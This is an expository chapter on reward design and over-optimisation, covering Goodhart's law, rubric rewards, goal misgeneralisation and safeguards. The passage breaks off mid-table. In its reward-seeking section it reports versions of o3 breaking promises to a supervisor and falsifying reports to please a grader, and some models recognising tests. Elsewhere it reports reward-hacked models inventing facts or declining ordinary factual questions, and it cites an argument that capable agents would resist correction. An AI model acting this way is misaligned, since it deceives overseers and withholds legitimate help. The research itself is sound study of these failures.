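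In one example, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, to find out which versions of this process work. It implements 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines promising ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers found no other consistent differences among the methods.

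They also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- giving it a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by how often the policy succeeds at the task
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of at the end

Popular additions, such as advice on writing rewards or the simulator's source code, showed no clear benefit. The researchers then tried 24 combinations of choices for modifying one existing method. The resulting method and a close variant took the top two places overall, even without the tasks used for development. All the tests involved robot control. The same language model wrote all the rewards in the main comparison, so other models might benefit from different choices.

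Revising a reward did not bring it closer to the benchmark's own reward. The researchers measured the distance between the two, ignoring safe shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, and rose in 10. The distance was also almost uncorrelated with the trained policy's score. The search therefore finds rewards that are easier to train on, but does not recover the benchmark's reward.

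Most of these methods need someone to write a measure of success first, because the system uses it to choose among the candidates. A language model can then reduce optimisation error, but any misspecification in the measure remains. The unnatural walking and crawling policies and the care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm came from this kind of search.

The only raters were two of the study's authors, who watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed its task but only 0.54 on whether it did so naturally. The result for walking and crawling is still fairly secure, since 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible score. For the other tasks, ratings from more people could change the results.

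Some methods replace the written measure with a model that judges images from each run. On policies with low benchmark scores, this judge was about as accurate as the human raters. On policies with high scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the raters. The judge is therefore least reliable when the search is comparing good policies.

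### Rubrics as rewards

For written answers, an expert can describe what a good answer contains, and a language model can check each answer against that list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists, called rubrics, to train a language model on medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own rubric, and the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

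where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of common errors 0.9.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one common error to avoid, with weights that add up to 5.3.

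An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recommends all 780 units meets one essential and one important criterion, so it earns 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32. An answer that recommends 150 units without explanation meets only one essential criterion and earns 1/5.3, or about 0.19. The weighted sum ranks the dangerous advice above the safe one. A designer could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer with an unsafe dose.

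In the most successful version in the study, a language model read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, instead of using fixed weights. On HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on marks given without a rubric. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model in six ways on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

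| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics from a language model were about as good as the physicians', but only when the model had a reference answer. The medical training set of about 20,000 questions used such rubrics, so most of the expertise came from the reference answers. In another comparison, removing the criteria about common errors made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which errors matter.

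GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, graded answers both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning what this model scores highly. The method also improved results by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where scores depend much less on the grader.

Developers can combine rubrics with rewards that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either type of reward alone.

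*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used both finance experts and a language model to define the reward for a model that rewrites search queries. The researchers wanted to make the most of the experts' scarce time. The experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the names and numbers in the question. Before training, they checked that a language model using these criteria ranked queries as the experts did. The reward combined the language model's grades with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

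Graded marks help because the researchers trained with GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time, and a right-or-wrong reward then provides no signal. Rewards differed within 44% of groups under the combined reward, compared with 6.5% under a right-or-wrong one. The share of searches with an answer in the top three results rose by up to 6%. But the researchers tested the method on a public collection of general questions, so its value for financial documents is unproven. The comparison with a right-or-wrong reward also doesn't separate the effect of the experts' criteria from that of the more finely graded search measure.

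## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect objective

Hand-written rewards, reward models and rubrics are all proxies, so a designer must decide how hard to optimise them. Some proxies keep working however hard training optimises them, which makes the usual warning, Goodhart's law, too strong if taken literally. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

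El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made the law precise by writing the proxy as

$$M=G+\xi$$

where $G$ is the true value of the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. They treat optimisation as selection. From a large set of candidates, such as possible networks or possible replies, the optimiser keeps only those whose proxy value is above a threshold, and then raises the threshold.

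Suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) then gives the expected goal value of a candidate whose proxy value is 4:

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=4]=4\times\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi)}=2$$

A candidate with a proxy value of 6 has an expected goal value of 3, because half of the high score is luck. The proxy therefore overstates the result, but optimising it harder still improves the expected goal value.

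### Why extreme errors matter most

The result changes if extreme discrepancies are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose half of a model's possible replies are good ($G=1$) and half are bad ($G=0$), and the score is $G$ plus an independent discrepancy of one of three kinds. The last five columns give the share of good replies among those that score at least the amount shown.

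| Discrepancy | Correlation of score with goal | 1.1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.45 | 77% | 87% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 0.71 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Power law, above $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^3$ | 0.99 | 99.9% | 89% | 66% | 58% | 51% |

The power-law score has the highest correlation with the goal, and its errors are usually tiny. Yet selecting replies that score at least 100 is hardly better than picking replies at random. A good reply needs an error of 99 to reach that score and a bad one needs an error of 100, and a power law makes these almost equally likely. With normally distributed errors, an error of 100 is so much rarer than one of 99 that almost every reply with such a score is good.

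A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are relatively common, as they are in a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law. They derive a rough rule for such cases, which implies that selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive if the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

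*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four regimes by what happens as the proxy approaches its maximum.

| Regime | Effect on the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, though its correlation with the proxy among the selected candidates falls to zero | Two independent normal curves |
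| Weak | Its expected value stays below its maximum | The exponential and power-law rows above |
| Strong | It approaches its minimum | Large discrepancies that go with bad outcomes |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more broadly, for any case where the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the selected candidates. The power-law row counts as strong by that definition, although the goal only falls back to its starting average.

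Optimisation generally leaves the goal worse off than no optimisation only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the largest discrepancies occur when the goal is close to zero, its minimum. The expected goal then shrinks like $1/m^{b-1}$ as the threshold $m$ rises, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 if $b=3$ and by 16 if $b=5$, so a lighter tail makes the outcome worse in this example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the discrepancy has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, so a designer who checked only the size of typical errors would miss the problem.

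### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without random error if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a world with several valuable attributes, only some of which appear in the proxy. More of each attribute is always better, but all of them draw on a shared, limited resource. The optimiser pushes the proxy as high as that resource allows.

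They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In one of their examples, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of all four, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The starting values below are invented.

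| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the loss to have no limit, their main theorem requires that the omitted attributes can become very bad and that no attribute can grow enough to make up for that indefinitely. In the table, diversity and well-being stop at zero, so the damage is modest. If the site could raise revenue without using any attention that diversity and well-being need, there would be no damage. It therefore helps a designer to ask whether the unmeasured outcomes compete with the measured ones for time, money or attention.

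If the optimiser could hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, every gain in the proxy would also raise the overall value. In the example, revenue and engagement could then rise to about 2.7 each, for an overall value of 18.5, which is better than at the start but worse than the 20 available by stopping optimisation partway. The system would also have to leave unchanged a long list of things that nobody wrote down.

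### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised against these proxies while tracking the gold reward. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

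One method was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, so overshooting by a factor of two loses the whole gain. The researchers fitted this curve to data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward. A decline like this can't happen if the errors are independent and normal, so the proxies' errors were of a worse kind.

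*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for training with rubrics. During medical training, the true score on a different test peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600 while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

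The decline can also start almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. That is only 14 cases, but by the end of training, 141 of 320 test cases had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

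True quality need not decline, however. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks every output correctly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and true quality levelled off instead of falling. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in quality.

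The models learned different behaviours depending on the errors in their reward model. One reward model rewarded confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Another rewarded appearing diligent, and models trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

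More preference data makes a proxy safer to push, but slowly. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 replies, the unmatched share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain for a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal curve:

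$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons and about 14.5 for a million. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 21%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted growth with $M$ fitted the results well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. A designer could use the formula to choose a first value for $K$, but should not assume that value is safe, because the legal model got worse at a divergence below 0.01.

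### The argument for a limit

Maier and colleagues argue from Goodhart's law that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Misspecification and training errors leave a discrepancy between what developers want and what they get.
2. The effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of this discrepancy compared with the tail of the goal.
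3. Nobody can write the goal as a formula, so nobody can measure these tails.
4. In a general-purpose system, the discrepancy can grow in many directions, so the harmful regime is a plausible default.
5. Developers therefore cannot locate the breaking point in advance.
6. Past that point, a capable agent would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any objective. The resulting loss of control could be irreversible.
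7. Developers should therefore stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of the model.

The theorems support the second step for particular families of distributions and for selection from a fixed set of candidates. They do not cover gradient descent on a neural network. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example also shows that the tails alone do not determine the outcome, because how the discrepancy depends on the goal matters too.

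The fourth step is an assumption. A discrepancy with many independent sources need not have a heavy tail, since the sum of many small independent errors is close to a normal curve. Heavy tails are more likely when errors amplify each other. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation program whose proxy underestimated how addictive its content was. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but of 100,000 versions of the program, the one with the highest proxy value scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They say this simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

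There is little direct evidence on the tails of reward model errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors also have light tails, but the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of true quality. Future reward models may also differ.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also argue for limits, but without relying on tails. They prove that a fixed score for outcomes is safe for a highly capable agent to maximise only if it contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case some outcomes are out of reach.

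They expect this amount to be prohibitive, perhaps millions of terabytes, but it depends heavily on the inputs. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time, and each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, then the minimum is about 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, which is easy to supply. Their larger figure requires safe outcomes to be astronomically rare. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one known group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. They also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can be better than none, even with a proxy that contains very little information.

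### Finding the turning point by checking

Maier and colleagues are right, in the fifth step of their argument, that the breaking point is unknown in advance, but a developer may still be able to find it during training. Medical experts could mark a sample of answers at regular intervals, and the developer could stop training when the marks fall. Gao and colleagues found the peaks in their experiments by checking regularly against a gold reward that took little computation.

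Such checks need large samples. Suppose experts mark each answer right or wrong, and the share of right answers falls from 31% to 28%, about the size of the medical decline in *Rubric Dropout*. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the experts would have to mark about 1,850 answers at each check, or somewhat fewer if every check used the same questions. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that reliably measuring the correlation between a proxy and an expert's scores took around 1,000 samples.

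A fall in the marks may not be permanent either. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the goal's value rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable.

Rare disasters are harder to rule out. If none of 1,850 answers recommends a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600. The experts' marks are also a proxy, and a developer who keeps choosing the version with the best marks is optimising them, though much less strongly than training optimises the reward.

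So when a system's mistakes are visible and reversible, the argument supports frequent checks more than a limit fixed in advance. A fixed limit makes more sense when the first serious failure could be irreversible, because a check would then come too late. The argument for a fixed limit depends on the sixth step, about agents resisting correction, which the theorems on Goodhart's law don't cover.

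### Practical limits and their costs

| Limit | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Checks against the goal, or a guessed margin | Real improvements that would have come later |
| Reference penalty | A starting model that already behaves acceptably | Good behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produces |
| Pessimism | An estimate of where the proxy is unreliable | Good options that are unfamiliar |
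| A smaller network | A task that a smaller network can still do | Accuracy, because approximation error rises |

A reference penalty reduces the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The gold reward stopped changing sooner, but at any given divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

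The penalty discourages new skills as well as new exploits. If the starting model produces a kind of reply once in a million attempts, a model that produces it every time has a divergence of $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8, from the starting model, whether the reply is good or bad. But loosening the penalty also amplifies the reward model's errors, as in the example of the dangerous dose.

Even a strict penalty on divergence can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points to one reply in a million and about 0 to the rest. Producing that reply once in 1,000 attempts raises the average reward by about 10 but adds only about 0.006 to the divergence, and the other 999 replies need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. When errors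 are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty works as intended.

They also searched for extreme scores in a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of replies would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only 0.03, so this exploit was not worthwhile. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but the designer can then no longer reward exceptionally good replies in proportion to their quality.

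A common form of pessimism is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical case for combining reward models, but Wang and colleagues got poor results when they used the lower of two scores. Independent judges preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 61.4% of the time with this method, compared with 66.6% without any remedy. Both reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so they may have shared many errors. A penalty for long replies did worse, at 60.4%.

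Random audits worked better. For a random share of replies, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold reward and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score had been much too high. Auditing 20% of replies with a small penalty raised the judges' preference to 71.4%. Auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave 67.2%, barely better than no audits, partly because a few huge penalties made the training signal erratic. Auditing 20% of replies required about 61,000 audits over the run, which is feasible for a larger model but not for doctors.

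A developer can also retrain the proxy as the model changes. Marklund and colleagues recommend this over a fixed objective, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. How long an updated proxy remains useful depends on what it learned from. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust to over-optimisation.

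## Testing the trained network against the goal

After training, the designer must check whether the network achieves the domain goal and, if it falls short, find out why. The wrong remedy can waste a lot of money, since training a larger network won't correct bad labels. The designer can narrow down the cause by measuring the error on the training data, the error on new data from the same source, and the results in daily use.

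### Finding the larger gap

Suppose a hospital needs a network that misreads at most 2% of chest X-rays, and radiologists agree that the images contain enough information to achieve that error rate.

| Training error | Error on new data | Likely cause | Next experiment | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | Approximation or optimisation error | Train for longer, then try a larger network | A larger or better-structured network, or an easier loss |
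| 1% | 9% | Estimation error | Train on half the data and compare | More data, especially near the decision surface |
| 1% | 1%, but poor results in use | Misspecification or changed conditions | Label a sample from daily use by the original rules | A new label or loss, or data from the new conditions |

When the training error is 9%, training on only 100 images is a quick check for faults in the program. Most networks should fit so few images almost perfectly, so a failure suggests a fault such as labels attached to the wrong images. If longer training or a different step size lowers the error on the full set, the problem was optimisation error. If only a larger network helps, approximation error is more likely, although larger networks are often easier to train too.

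When the error is 1% on the training images and 9% on new ones, the hospital can estimate how much more data would help. Suppose the error on new images was 12% when the network was trained on half the data and 9% when it was trained on all of it. If every further doubling also removes a quarter of the error, reaching 2% would take about 38 times as many training images. Adding images that are hard to classify usually improves the network more than adding random ones, because mistakes are concentrated near the decision surface. The test images should remain a random sample, or the measured error will be too high.

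When both errors are 1% but doctors are unhappy, the hospital can have radiologists label 1,000 recent X-rays by the original rules. If the network misreads 10% of them, conditions have changed, perhaps because of a new scanner. If it still misreads 1%, it is doing what it was trained to do, and the problem is in the labels or the loss. For example, the labels might record who had pneumonia, when the doctors need to know who requires treatment.

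A network often misses its target for more than one reason. If the target error is 2% and the network has an error of 5% on the training data and 9% on new data, 3 points of the excess appear in training and another 4 only on new data, so estimation error is the slightly larger problem. Small test sets can also mislead. Two mistakes in 200 images is an error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

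### Networks with equal scores

Two networks with the same loss can behave differently in conditions the test data do not cover. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the same source but behave differently on data from other sources.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same photographs. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 points on pixelated ones. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report the same pattern in medical imaging. The performance of models for detecting eye disease varied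 more than expected on images from a type of camera not used in training, and the performance of models for skin conditions varied between skin types even though their overall accuracy was stable.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found an even larger contrast in speech recognition. They adapted one speech model six times from the same starting weights, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six runs had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on new audiobook recordings, but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

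The differences also affected fairness. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between runs, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Using 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the influence of the seed but did not remove it. Making three passes through the original data instead of one didn't help.

Comparisons between single training runs are therefore weak evidence. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. A designer can train several copies and put each through stress tests. The 2020 underspecification paper describes three kinds:

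- measuring results separately for each group of cases
- testing on data from changed conditions
- changing one detail that should not matter and checking whether the output changes

These tests can reveal differences between networks that ordinary test data do not, but only for the groups, conditions and details the designer thought to include.

### Shortcuts in the data

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong solution. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to the task.

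Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 40% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A network that identifies the hospital and ignores the lungs has an AUC of about 0.79, counting ties as half. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, so calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would expose the shortcut.

More data from the same two hospitals would not remove this shortcut. When the image leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, even the Bayes-optimal classifier for this population uses the hospital, because illness is more common at one of them. The designer has to add data in which the hospital doesn't predict illness, or remove signs of the hospital from the images. The 2020 underspecification paper cites a similar case, a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around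 moles because they suspected cancer.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A related failure in reinforcement learning is goal misgeneralisation, in which the trained program remains skilful in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to encourage.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

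A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) shows why a simple success rate can mislead. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels without seeking it out, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

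Later work found that a few varied levels are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner misses at most 1% of the available reward, so training that stops within 1% of the optimum may leave it with this habit. In two of their three environments, ordinary training failed until the intended goal and the simpler one required different behavior in about 10% of levels, while in the third, 1% was enough.

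They also tried choosing training levels by regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all versions of this method worked when 1% of mazes separated the goals. The most advanced version worked in all three environments at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it needed a separate program to calculate the best possible score. When they instead estimated that score from past attempts, one version did worse than ordinary training on a harder task with keys and chests.

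The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to train on them. If every available level has the cheese in the corner and the program cannot create others, choosing levels by regret does not help.

### What a loss is for

These failures bear on a dispute about the role of a loss. One side wants a loss whose optimum is the desired behaviour, as in the theories of scoring rules and surrogate losses, so that better training brings the network closer to the goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher whom Højmark and colleagues cite, replies that a loss is a tool for shaping the network and need not express the goal. On this view, the designer should ask what behaviour a particular training process will produce, and may accept a loss with an undesirable optimum if the resulting network behaves well.

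CoinRun supports part of Turner's argument. The reward was correct, but the agent still learned the wrong behaviour. If the agent had been rewarded for reaching the place where the coin stood in training, every training attempt would have earned the same score. With the same random seed, training would have produced the same network, because the reward's values in situations that never occur in training don't affect the weights.

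But the optimum is often a good guide to what the network learns when training covers the relevant cases thoroughly, as it was for the blurred weather maps and the circling racing boat. Turner's approach also requires predicting which behaviour a given loss and dataset will produce, and no general theory does this for large networks. A designer is therefore safer with a loss whose optimum is acceptable, but still has to test what the network learned.

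Turner also expects that trained systems will generally not pursue reward for its own sake. A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, provides evidence on a related question. Højmark and colleagues asked whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call this dependence reward-seeking.

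A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions can behave identically in ordinary training. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

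They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tasks, later versions of the model also more often followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. Their preference between two authorities changed much less when neither was the grader.

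The results are evidence against any expectation that training will leave a model indifferent to its grader. They do not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because the definition also includes models that please the grader for some other purpose. The results are also compatible with Turner's account of how training works, since reasoning about the grader may have earned high scores and training may have strengthened it for that reason.

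Varied training is less reliable here than in CoinRun. Moving the coin separates two goals, but a model that correctly predicts its grader scores well however the training tasks vary. A model may also do well on a safety test because it believes the test rewards good behaviour. Telling the model in the prompt that the grader prefers something else is not a reliable check, because some models recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

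### Safeguards for the remaining errors

Some errors will remain after testing, so designers also need ways to limit the harm. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies four strategies from other branches of engineering: removing the hazard, adding a safety reserve, failing safely, and setting procedures such as audits and operator training. In machine learning, removing the hazard can mean leaving out inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome, such as marks that identify a hospital. This may lower accuracy on the original data.

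One way to fail safely is the reject option, which passes uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a patient is ill with probability $p$, each mistake has a loss of 1, and a radiologist's review has a loss of 0.1. The better automatic decision has an expected loss of $\min(p,1-p)$, so review is the better choice when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

The range changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If the loss is 25 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, the average loss is $1-p$ for flagging and $25p$ for not flagging. Review then has the lowest average loss when $p$ is between 0.02 and 0.5. The loss for a review should include the reviewer's own mistakes, which can be considerable. In the care-management programme, doctors who could adjust the software's selections corrected little of its bias.

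Varshney warns that closeness to the decision surface is a poor measure of uncertainty where there is little training data. There, the position of the surface depends on the network's design and training method, so the network may give a confident answer about an image unlike any it was trained on. Cases with rare combinations of features should therefore go to a person, whatever the predicted probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a similar approach for reinforcement learning, in which an agent detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert for help, incurring a penalty.

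A safety reserve allows for conditions that the designer cannot predict. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown condition, $R(h,\theta)$ for the risk of network $h$ under it, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk achievable by a designer who knew the condition. The designer can choose the network with the smallest value of either

$$\max_\theta\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\theta\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

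Varshney compares the ratio to an engineer's safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. The two measures can rank networks differently. In the invented example below, a hospital doesn't know which scanner it will use.

| | Risk with old scanner | Risk with new scanner | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 0.01 | 0.04 | | |
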